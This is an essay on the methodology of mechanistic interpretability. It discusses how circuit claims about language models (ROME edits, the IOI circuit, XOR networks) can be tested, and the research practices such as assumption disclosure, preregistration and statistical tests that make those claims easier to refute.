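Makelov and colleagues used the same idea to reinterpret a result about factual recall. Kevin Meng and colleagues had developed two methods, causal tracing and ROME. Causal tracing locates a fact in a language model by using denoising to find components that restore it. ROME edits a fact by changing the weights of one MLP, so that the model will, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

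It seems natural to edit a fact where tracing finds it. But Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the location of a fact according to tracing says little about which layer is best to edit. ROME can succeed even in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored. The failed prediction rested on two claims:

- The model stores the fact in the layers that tracing picks out.
- Editing works best where the model stores the fact.

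Someone who trusts the second claim can conclude that the fact is stored somewhere else, or not in any one place. Tracing may have found a layer that the information only passes through. Someone who trusts the first claim can instead conclude that an edit can work without changing the stored fact. Similarly, a printer can correct an error in the original text or stick a label over it on the page, so a label that works isn't evidence that the error began on the page.

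Makelov and colleagues give a reason to doubt the second claim. ROME changes an MLP's output weights from W to W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For an activation x, this adds (b · x)a to the output. The vector b detects the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and adding a leads to the new answer. Intervening along one direction in the MLP's activations has almost the same form, since it also adds a fixed vector scaled by an amount that depends on x.

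Makelov and colleagues found directions that approximately reproduced ROME's edits in GPT-2 XL, then removed the part of each direction that the output weights ignore. Every score then fell below 0.001, on a scale where 1 means the model gives the new answer a probability of 1. An edit can therefore work through the kind of unused pathway found in the IOI experiment. They expect such pathways in most MLPs between two components that share information, which would explain why ROME works in so many layers.

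In a related experiment, they trained DAS directions that changed the model's answer for a single pair of facts. Zhengxuan Wu and his co-authors objected that directions trained and tested on the same pair would probably not generalize to other facts. Their objection is a good reason not to treat the directions as explanations of how the model recalls facts. It matters less to the argument about editing, which requires only that some directions can change an answer without containing the fact.

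This explanation protects the storage account from Hase and colleagues' result, but also removes some of the account's support. If an edit can succeed almost anywhere, a successful edit in the layer that tracing identified isn't evidence that the model stores the fact there.

A better test would look for an effect that a new signal alone shouldn't produce. If an edit changed what the model knows about the Eiffel Tower, answers to related questions should change too. Makelov and colleagues cite two studies in which they often didn't. That fits the idea that edits cover up a fact without changing it, but a defender of the storage account could say that the model stores the related facts separately. The dispute remains open because nobody has found a test of storage that both sides would accept.

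### When every account passes

In the dispute over facts, a prediction failed and researchers disagree about what to blame. A different problem arises when several incompatible accounts pass every test. Checking the ablation, the code or the metric won't help researchers choose between them. Philosophers call this problem contrastive underdetermination.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that they could list a huge number of possible accounts. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

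The team first looked for circuits by deleting parts of the network and keeping every remaining subnetwork that still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. An account passed if changing those neurons always affected the output as the algorithm predicted. Another 159 accounts passed, including at least one for each algorithm.

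As the team increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one account by the first method, and fewer than 2% did by the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Selecting for simplicity also left more than one account.

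These totals exaggerate how many different algorithms there are, because Méloux and colleagues counted the same algorithm in two different places as two accounts. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so a false account has far fewer chances to fail than it would on a language task. On the other hand, the team required perfect scores, whereas researchers accepted the IOI circuit with a score of 87%. The team also checked one larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can make a complete list for a language model, so the number of accounts that would pass there is unknown.

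Whether this matters depends on what the account is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique account, and they think that stating such goals resolves the dispute over subspace patching. Stating them does resolve the part about control, but the accounts still conflict about which pathway the model normally uses.

For readers who do want a unique account, the team suggests stricter criteria, such as requiring an account to cover all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving any part out. They later proposed a statistical approach in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people because the analysis made thousands of comparisons without correcting for them. According to Lan and colleagues,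 the paper argues that interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of spurious patterns, so researchers should report their uncertainty and test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

An invented example shows why the alternatives matter. Suppose that two accounts of a network both give a 90% chance that a certain patch will reverse the output. A researcher who runs the patch a hundred times and gets 90 reversals has confirmed both accounts and learned nothing about which is better. Now suppose that for another patch, one account gives a 90% chance of reversal and the other 10%. Just four reversals in five runs favour the first account by 729 to 1:

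(0.9⁴ × 0.1) / (0.1⁴ × 0.9) = 729

Some of the best evidence in these disputes came from comparisons of this kind. Makelov and colleagues tried an MLP with random weights, and Wilson Wu and colleagues repeated the coset interventions on a network where the coset account had to be false. Both found that a result that had seemed to support an account also appeared where the account couldn't be true.

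A statistical test can compare only the alternatives that someone has thought of, and it can't separate accounts that make the same predictions. Duhem similarly argued that an experiment meant to decide between two theories can't establish either one, because both may be false. In 2023, a test of the matrix account against the coset account might have clearly favored one, but that account would still have been incomplete.

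## Which research practices make circuit claims easier to refute?

Circuit papers rarely list the assumptions that connect their experiments to their conclusions, so a reader can't tell in advance which excuses a defender might use later. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined ten interpretability papers and found no section devoted to identification assumptions, the conditions under which data can establish a causal claim. Two people then coded a larger set of 30 papers and again found no such section. Depending on how the coders' disagreements are settled, 19 to 26 of the 30 papers used a validation score such as faithfulness in place of the missing assumptions.

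These figures are weak evidence. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, not at random, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. For the set of 30, the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have seen a section on assumptions in the main text. The result of 0 out of 30 therefore adds little to the 0 out of 10. The coders also agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, which gives a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

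Lin and Liu also make mistakes about the IOI paper. They write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads, but the circuit has 26. They record no attempt to test an assumption, although Wang and colleagues did test whether their circuit was complete and reported that it failed the hardest version of the test. They also fault Wang and colleagues for not addressing an objection that Makelov and colleagues published a year later.

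Even so, the gap is probably real. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, still lists incompatible metrics, hand-picked examples and missing baselines among the field's problems.

### Listing the assumptions first

Lin and Liu propose that any paper making a causal claim should do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to establish it.
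3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each core assumption, run a test, show how the conclusion changes without it, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if core assumptions fail.

The assumptions to state for the IOI paper would include that the circuit contains every route the model uses to do the task, that patching doesn't activate unused routes, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Economists already state their assumptions, so although they still disagree about causes, they argue about assumptions that readers can see.

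The rule makes it harder to blame the experiment after a failed test. An author who has already written "patching activates no unused routes", and described how to check it, can't easily wait for an unwelcome result before raising the problem. The rule does much less about vague wording, since an author could list every assumption behind "head 9.9 is involved in IOI" and still claim almost nothing. The rule is also still a proposal, for which Lin and Liu supply templates covering four kinds of method, and they want conferences to add it to their submission checklists.

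### Naming the losing result in advance

Researchers can remedy vague wording by stating beforehand what result would show the claim to be wrong. Mechanistic Validity requires them to specify a metric, a threshold and a dataset in advance. Otherwise, the claim stays at "Proposed", the lowest verdict, however good the later evidence looks.

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C1 — Falsifiability* gives the example claim that the MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 small is a "primary causal locus" for subject-verb agreement. The test patches a direction in that MLP and counts how often the output changes as predicted, using 200 new prompts and three random seeds. The claim fails unless the patch beats a random direction by at least 0.10 in two of the three seeds. Anyone can check whether the result meets this threshold, but 0.10 seems low for a "primary" locus, because a part with a minor role might also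 reach it.

The three-part rule also doesn't explicitly require the author to specify the ablation in advance. In Zhang and colleagues' retest, the IOI circuit would have passed a threshold of 0.70 under mean ablation but not under resampling, so an author who had specified everything else in advance could still have determined the result by choosing the ablation.

Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity*, last updated in May 2026, calls the rule "aspirational" and mentions no published circuit paper that meets it. The guide also applies the rule inconsistently. Its IOI case study acknowledges that Wang and colleagues registered nothing in advance, but still gives the circuit an "implicit pass" on falsifiability and rates it above "Proposed".

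Since then, several interpretability studies have reported registering their plans. Mahale, for example, drafted two abstracts before the main run, one for each possible outcome. Mahale also kept a dated file of departures from the plan, noting whether each decision came before or after the result it affected.

Other studies also fixed what would happen after a failure:

- *Causal Structure is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled* (2026) follows "anti-rescue" rules. Nobody may change a threshold after seeing the data, add random seeds to improve a result or run a second replication. If a criterion fails, the researchers suspend the claim and run a set of diagnostic tests that they chose beforehand.
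- *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), on which rules a model keeps during training, sorts its predictions into passed, failed and "unscoreable". The last label applies when a check on the instrument or the intervention fails, and such a prediction can never later count as a pass or a failure.
- *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) separates the interventions that its researchers registered from controls they added during revision. They also repeated their main experiments on a second collection of text, and downgraded one pattern to a peculiarity of the first.

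Of these ideas, the "unscoreable" label best addresses the Duhem–Quine problem. A researcher can still blame a failed test on a faulty ablation, but only if a check chosen in advance shows the fault, and then the account can't pass that test either.

Preregistration is easier to fake in circuit research than in medicine. A clinical trial takes years, but an ablation in GPT-2 small can take minutes, so a researcher could run it, look at the result and then register the prediction. The date on the file would not reveal this, because it shows only when the file was saved. *Natural Ungrokking* partly addresses the problem by training three further models and leaving them unexamined for a later replication. For a circuit in one published model, the closest equivalent is to have someone else write the test sentences.

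### Predict, intervene, validate

*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, ICML 2026) combines registration with two further stages. The researcher first registers a prediction and tests it on models that were not used to form it. The researcher then runs interventions of varying strength, with controls for other explanations. Finally, the researcher tests whether the claim still holds in unfamiliar conditions, without adjusting any settings.

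The first stage helps prevent vague wording, the second helps prevent unexamined assumptions about the intervention, and the third makes it harder to defend a claim by replying that it was meant only for the original dataset.

Bugaud tried this on a mechanism in Elman networks, an early, simple kind of network that reads its input one step at a time. On 300 new models, 97.8% of the positive predictions were right, and they covered 92.0% of the positive cases. Of the 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed their registered thresholds, which is the most encouraging result because it shows that the procedure can refute claims.

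It is unknown whether the method would work as well for circuits in language models. It is meant for claims about a population of models, whereas the IOI account describes one set of weights. A researcher could test that account on new sentences, but testing it on new models would change the claim.

### Comparing a circuit with random ones

Researchers can base thresholds on comparisons instead of their own judgment. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues compared published circuits with the full model or with random circuits. They wrote five null hypotheses, which are statements that a statistical test retains unless the data make them implausible.

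| Test | Null hypothesis | A circuit passes if the data |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | On a random prompt, the circuit has a 40% to 60% chance of scoring higher than the model | Don't reject it |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the rest of the model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Don't reject it |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection changes the score by more than removing a randomly added one does, over 90% of the time | Don't reject it for any connection |
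| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Reject it |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | Reject it |

They ran the first three tests on six circuits. Two were in models compiled from known programs, and both passed all three tests. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models: IOI, the circuit for completing years, an induction circuit, and a circuit that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

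None of the discovered circuits passed the equivalence test. The IOI circuit scored higher than the model on 24% of prompts, and the others on 3% to 10%. Only the induction circuit passed the independence test. It also passed the minimality test, which the IOI and year circuits failed. It is unclear whether the Python circuit passed the minimality test, because it is listed as passing in the main text and failing in the appendix.

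Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the year circuit with little loss of faithfulness. Both circuits therefore included connections that had little measurable effect.

The discovered circuits did much better when compared with random ones. The IOI and year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of the four also did more damage to the model than removing an equally large random set of connections from the rest of it. A circuit could have failed these comparisons even if removing it had some effect.

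The tests also have flaws. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model but ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that always scores slightly lower therefore fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest passes. In the first three tests, the null hypothesis is also the one that favors the circuit claim, so almost any circuit will pass if there is too little data. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often that happens for the equivalence and independence tests, and their induction dataset had only 40 passages.

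The study also kept each circuit's original experimental setup, so a defender can still blame the ablation method for an unfavorable result. That explanation is somewhat plausible here, because removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when activations were replaced with values from an altered prompt. This didn't happen under zero ablation.

### Stopping when the number looks good

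A researcher who has fixed the metric and threshold can still choose when to stop testing. Suppose a circuit's true score is just under 0.90, and the researcher checks after every hundred prompts, planning to stop once the results seem to show a score above 0.90. Each check adds another chance of a false positive, but an ordinary 95% confidence interval accounts for only one check.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, replaces it with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with 95% probability, however often the researcher looks. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest versions extend this far on either side of the average:

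one check: √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

unlimited checks: √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

Here n is the number of tests and δ is the permitted chance of error, 0.05 for 95% confidence. The second formula gives each successive check a smaller share of the permitted error, and the shares add up to δ. After 2,000 tests, the margin is 0.030 for a single check and 0.070 for unlimited checks. A more elaborate version accounts for how much the scores actually vary, which reduced the margin to about 0.005 in the IOI experiments.

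The method also lets a researcher concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose a failure, as long as those cases get correspondingly less weight in the average. A researcher can also scan many parts and report the best, but must then divide the permitted error among all the parts scanned. For the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a total of 5% leaves about 0.035% for each.

Asiaee tested IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads by copying their activations from a clean run into a corrupted one. The 13-head circuit recovered an average of 97.2% of the original logit difference, and 357 tests were enough to certify a score of at least 95%. The statistics are sound, but a high score is very weak evidence for the account of how the circuit works. The three name movers alone recovered 96.4%, so the score barely differs between a circuit that includes the earlier steps of the algorithm and one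 that doesn't. Asiaee also counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, which hides the overshooting that Miller and colleagues found.

The choice of intervention affects the result here too. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee tested a simplified version that kept half the units in one layer. Its score was 0.990 when each unit had a 10% chance of receiving a value from another image, and 0.689 when the chance was 50%. Asiaee accepts that the method only estimates a chosen quantity and does not show whether it is the right quantity.

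The essay *your causal variables are irreducibly subjective* makes the same complaint about interpretability in general. It describes how John Snow traced cholera to water in 1854 by going door to door to find out which company supplied each house, work that no statistical model could have replaced.

### A test plan for head 9.9

A plan for studying a single head can combine these remedies. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting from the operation a part supposedly performs and working out what an intervention should and should not change. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on ablation alone, since a head can be important to a behaviour without having the role its label suggests.

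Nobody has run the following plan, and its thresholds are illustrative. The plan tests the claim that, at the end of an IOI sentence, head 9.9 attends to the indirect object and copies it to the output.

| Item | Fixed before the test |
|---|---|
| Sentences | 1,000 sentences from new templates, written by someone outside the project, with each name a single token and both name orders equally common |
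| Prediction 1, attention | In the untouched model, the head attends more to the indirect object than to any other name in at least 80% of sentences |
| Prediction 2, effect | Replacing what the head sends directly to the output with its value on a sentence about three unrelated people lowers the average logit difference by at least 0.3 |
| Prediction 3, copying | If the researcher forces the head to attend only to the subject, its direct contribution favours the subject over the indirect object in at least 90% of sentences |
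| Counts against the account | For any prediction, the whole confidence interval lies below the threshold |
| Counts as a pass | All three intervals lie above their thresholds |
| Undecided | Any other result |

The third prediction is the riskiest. If the head copies whatever it attends to, redirecting its attention to "John" should make it promote "John". If it still promotes "Mary", it isn't copying what it attends to, even if the model depends heavily on the head.

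The researcher runs five checks before looking at the result, one for each assumption that a defender might later blame.

| Assumption | Check |
|---|---|
| The replacement removes the name | On the replacement sentences, the head's direct contribution favours neither original name by more than 0.05 on average |
| No other part compensates | Later parts and the final rescaling stay at their usual values throughout |
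| The metric can register the effect | Adding an artificial 0.3 in favour of the right name at the head's output raises the logit difference by 0.3 |
| The sentences pose the IOI task | The untouched model prefers the right name in at least 95% of them |
| The code is right | Replacing the head's output with an identical copy changes nothing, and the original templates reproduce the published drop for head 9.9 and rise for head 10.7 |

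If a check fails, the test is unscoreable. The researcher fixes the fault and starts again with fresh sentences.

The check uses all the sentences, regardless of where head 9.9 attends. The account includes the claim that the head attends to the right name, so discarding sentences in which it attends to the wrong one, on the ground that they don't engage the mechanism, would remove the evidence that could refute the account.

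*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) shows why the code check is needed. A natural way to ablate one head in code is to set part of the attention layer's output to zero. But the layer has already mixed its heads together by then, so the code removes a bit of every head. On a copying task, the effects measured this way had almost no correlation with those from correct code (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

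Failing any one of the three predictions would reject the account, so each uses a 98.3% interval to keep the total chance of a wrong rejection below 5%. If the effect has a standard deviation of about 1 across sentences, 1,000 sentences are enough to estimate the average in prediction 2 to within about 0.08. A small pilot on separate sentences can show whether that standard deviation is realistic. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) proposes such pilots so that researchers can register a claim together with the amount of testing it will need.

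If a circuit claim fails under this plan, its defenders can honestly keep it only by restricting it to the original templates. Readers would see that the claim had been narrowed, because the model itself had solved the new sentences.

### Letting other people check

An author's own checks help other researchers only if the author reports them. Lan and colleagues, who began from the dispute over group multiplication, want to make checking a shared and continuous job. They propose a platform for replications, negative results and criticisms that don't fit into papers. The platform would also host guidelines that researchers can dispute and revise. They also propose software that traces each claim back to the assumptions and experiments behind it.

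Tracing which tests rely on which assumptions would be the software's most useful feature for dealing with convenient excuses. If someone explains away a failed test by saying that mean ablation leaves a certain signal in place, the software could flag every successful test that assumed the opposite. At present, people can use an excuse to defend one account without anyone checking how it affects the others.

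Lan and colleagues say that the platform has no users yet, and in November 2026 *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described it as something researchers had "called for". Automated checking has at least been tried. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) introduces an AI agent that reads the written report and runs the code behind it, and applies the agent to 30 pieces of interpretability research by people and AI systems. Such an agent might well catch a bug or a conclusion that the results don't support, but it can't supply a prediction that the author never made.

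### Objections

Researchers who are still exploring a model need loose ideas, and requiring thresholds could lead them to test the wrong thing precisely. Lan and colleagues agree that informality helps a young field, but they think interpretability is now ready for some standards. Researchers can still explore after registering a plan. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) records each change of plan as a dated amendment, so readers can separate what the researchers predicted from what they discovered.

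Strict thresholds can even help exploration. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) credits them with three of the project's most useful results, because when a claim clearly failed, the researchers had to look for another explanation instead of weakening the claim. The objection is therefore a good reason to let researchers publish untested ideas, provided they label them as untested.

Disclosure could also turn into boilerplate. Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should distinguish substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones, but their own audit makes it hard to believe that reviewers can, since two coders with a written guide agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper had disclosed anything. I would trust registered predictions more than a section on assumptions, because a numerical threshold is much harder to satisfy with empty words.

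An arbitrary threshold can still make a claim easier to refute, as long as nobody can move it after seeing the result. Nothing in the IOI account implies 0.3 instead of 0.2, for example. Comparing circuits with random ones doesn't remove the arbitrary choice, because Shi and colleagues still had to choose 90%. Researchers can also report the size of the effect, so that readers can apply a different threshold, and check whether the choice matters. Mahale had to divide circuits into size classes at arbitrary points, and found that with other divisions the rate of disagreement varied only between 70% and 77%.

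The last objection is that a useful tool may not need a true account. ROME can change a model's answer about the Eiffel Tower whether or not the model stores the fact at the edited location. Lin and Liu accept this and exempt papers that make no causal claim. But a test must still be able to disprove a claim that a tool is useful. Lan and colleagues point out that a method for steering a model "works" only relative to some definition of steering well. The essay *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability* suggests defining a successful repair to a model as one that removes the unwanted behaviour throughout a stated range of inputs and does no other damage within that range.

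An engineer can meet that standard without a circuit account, but needs one to predict what will happen outside the tested range. Lee and colleagues argue that interpretations have to be falsifiable before anyone can use them to find the internal fault behind a bad output. An engineer who relies on a false account will look for the fault in the wrong place.
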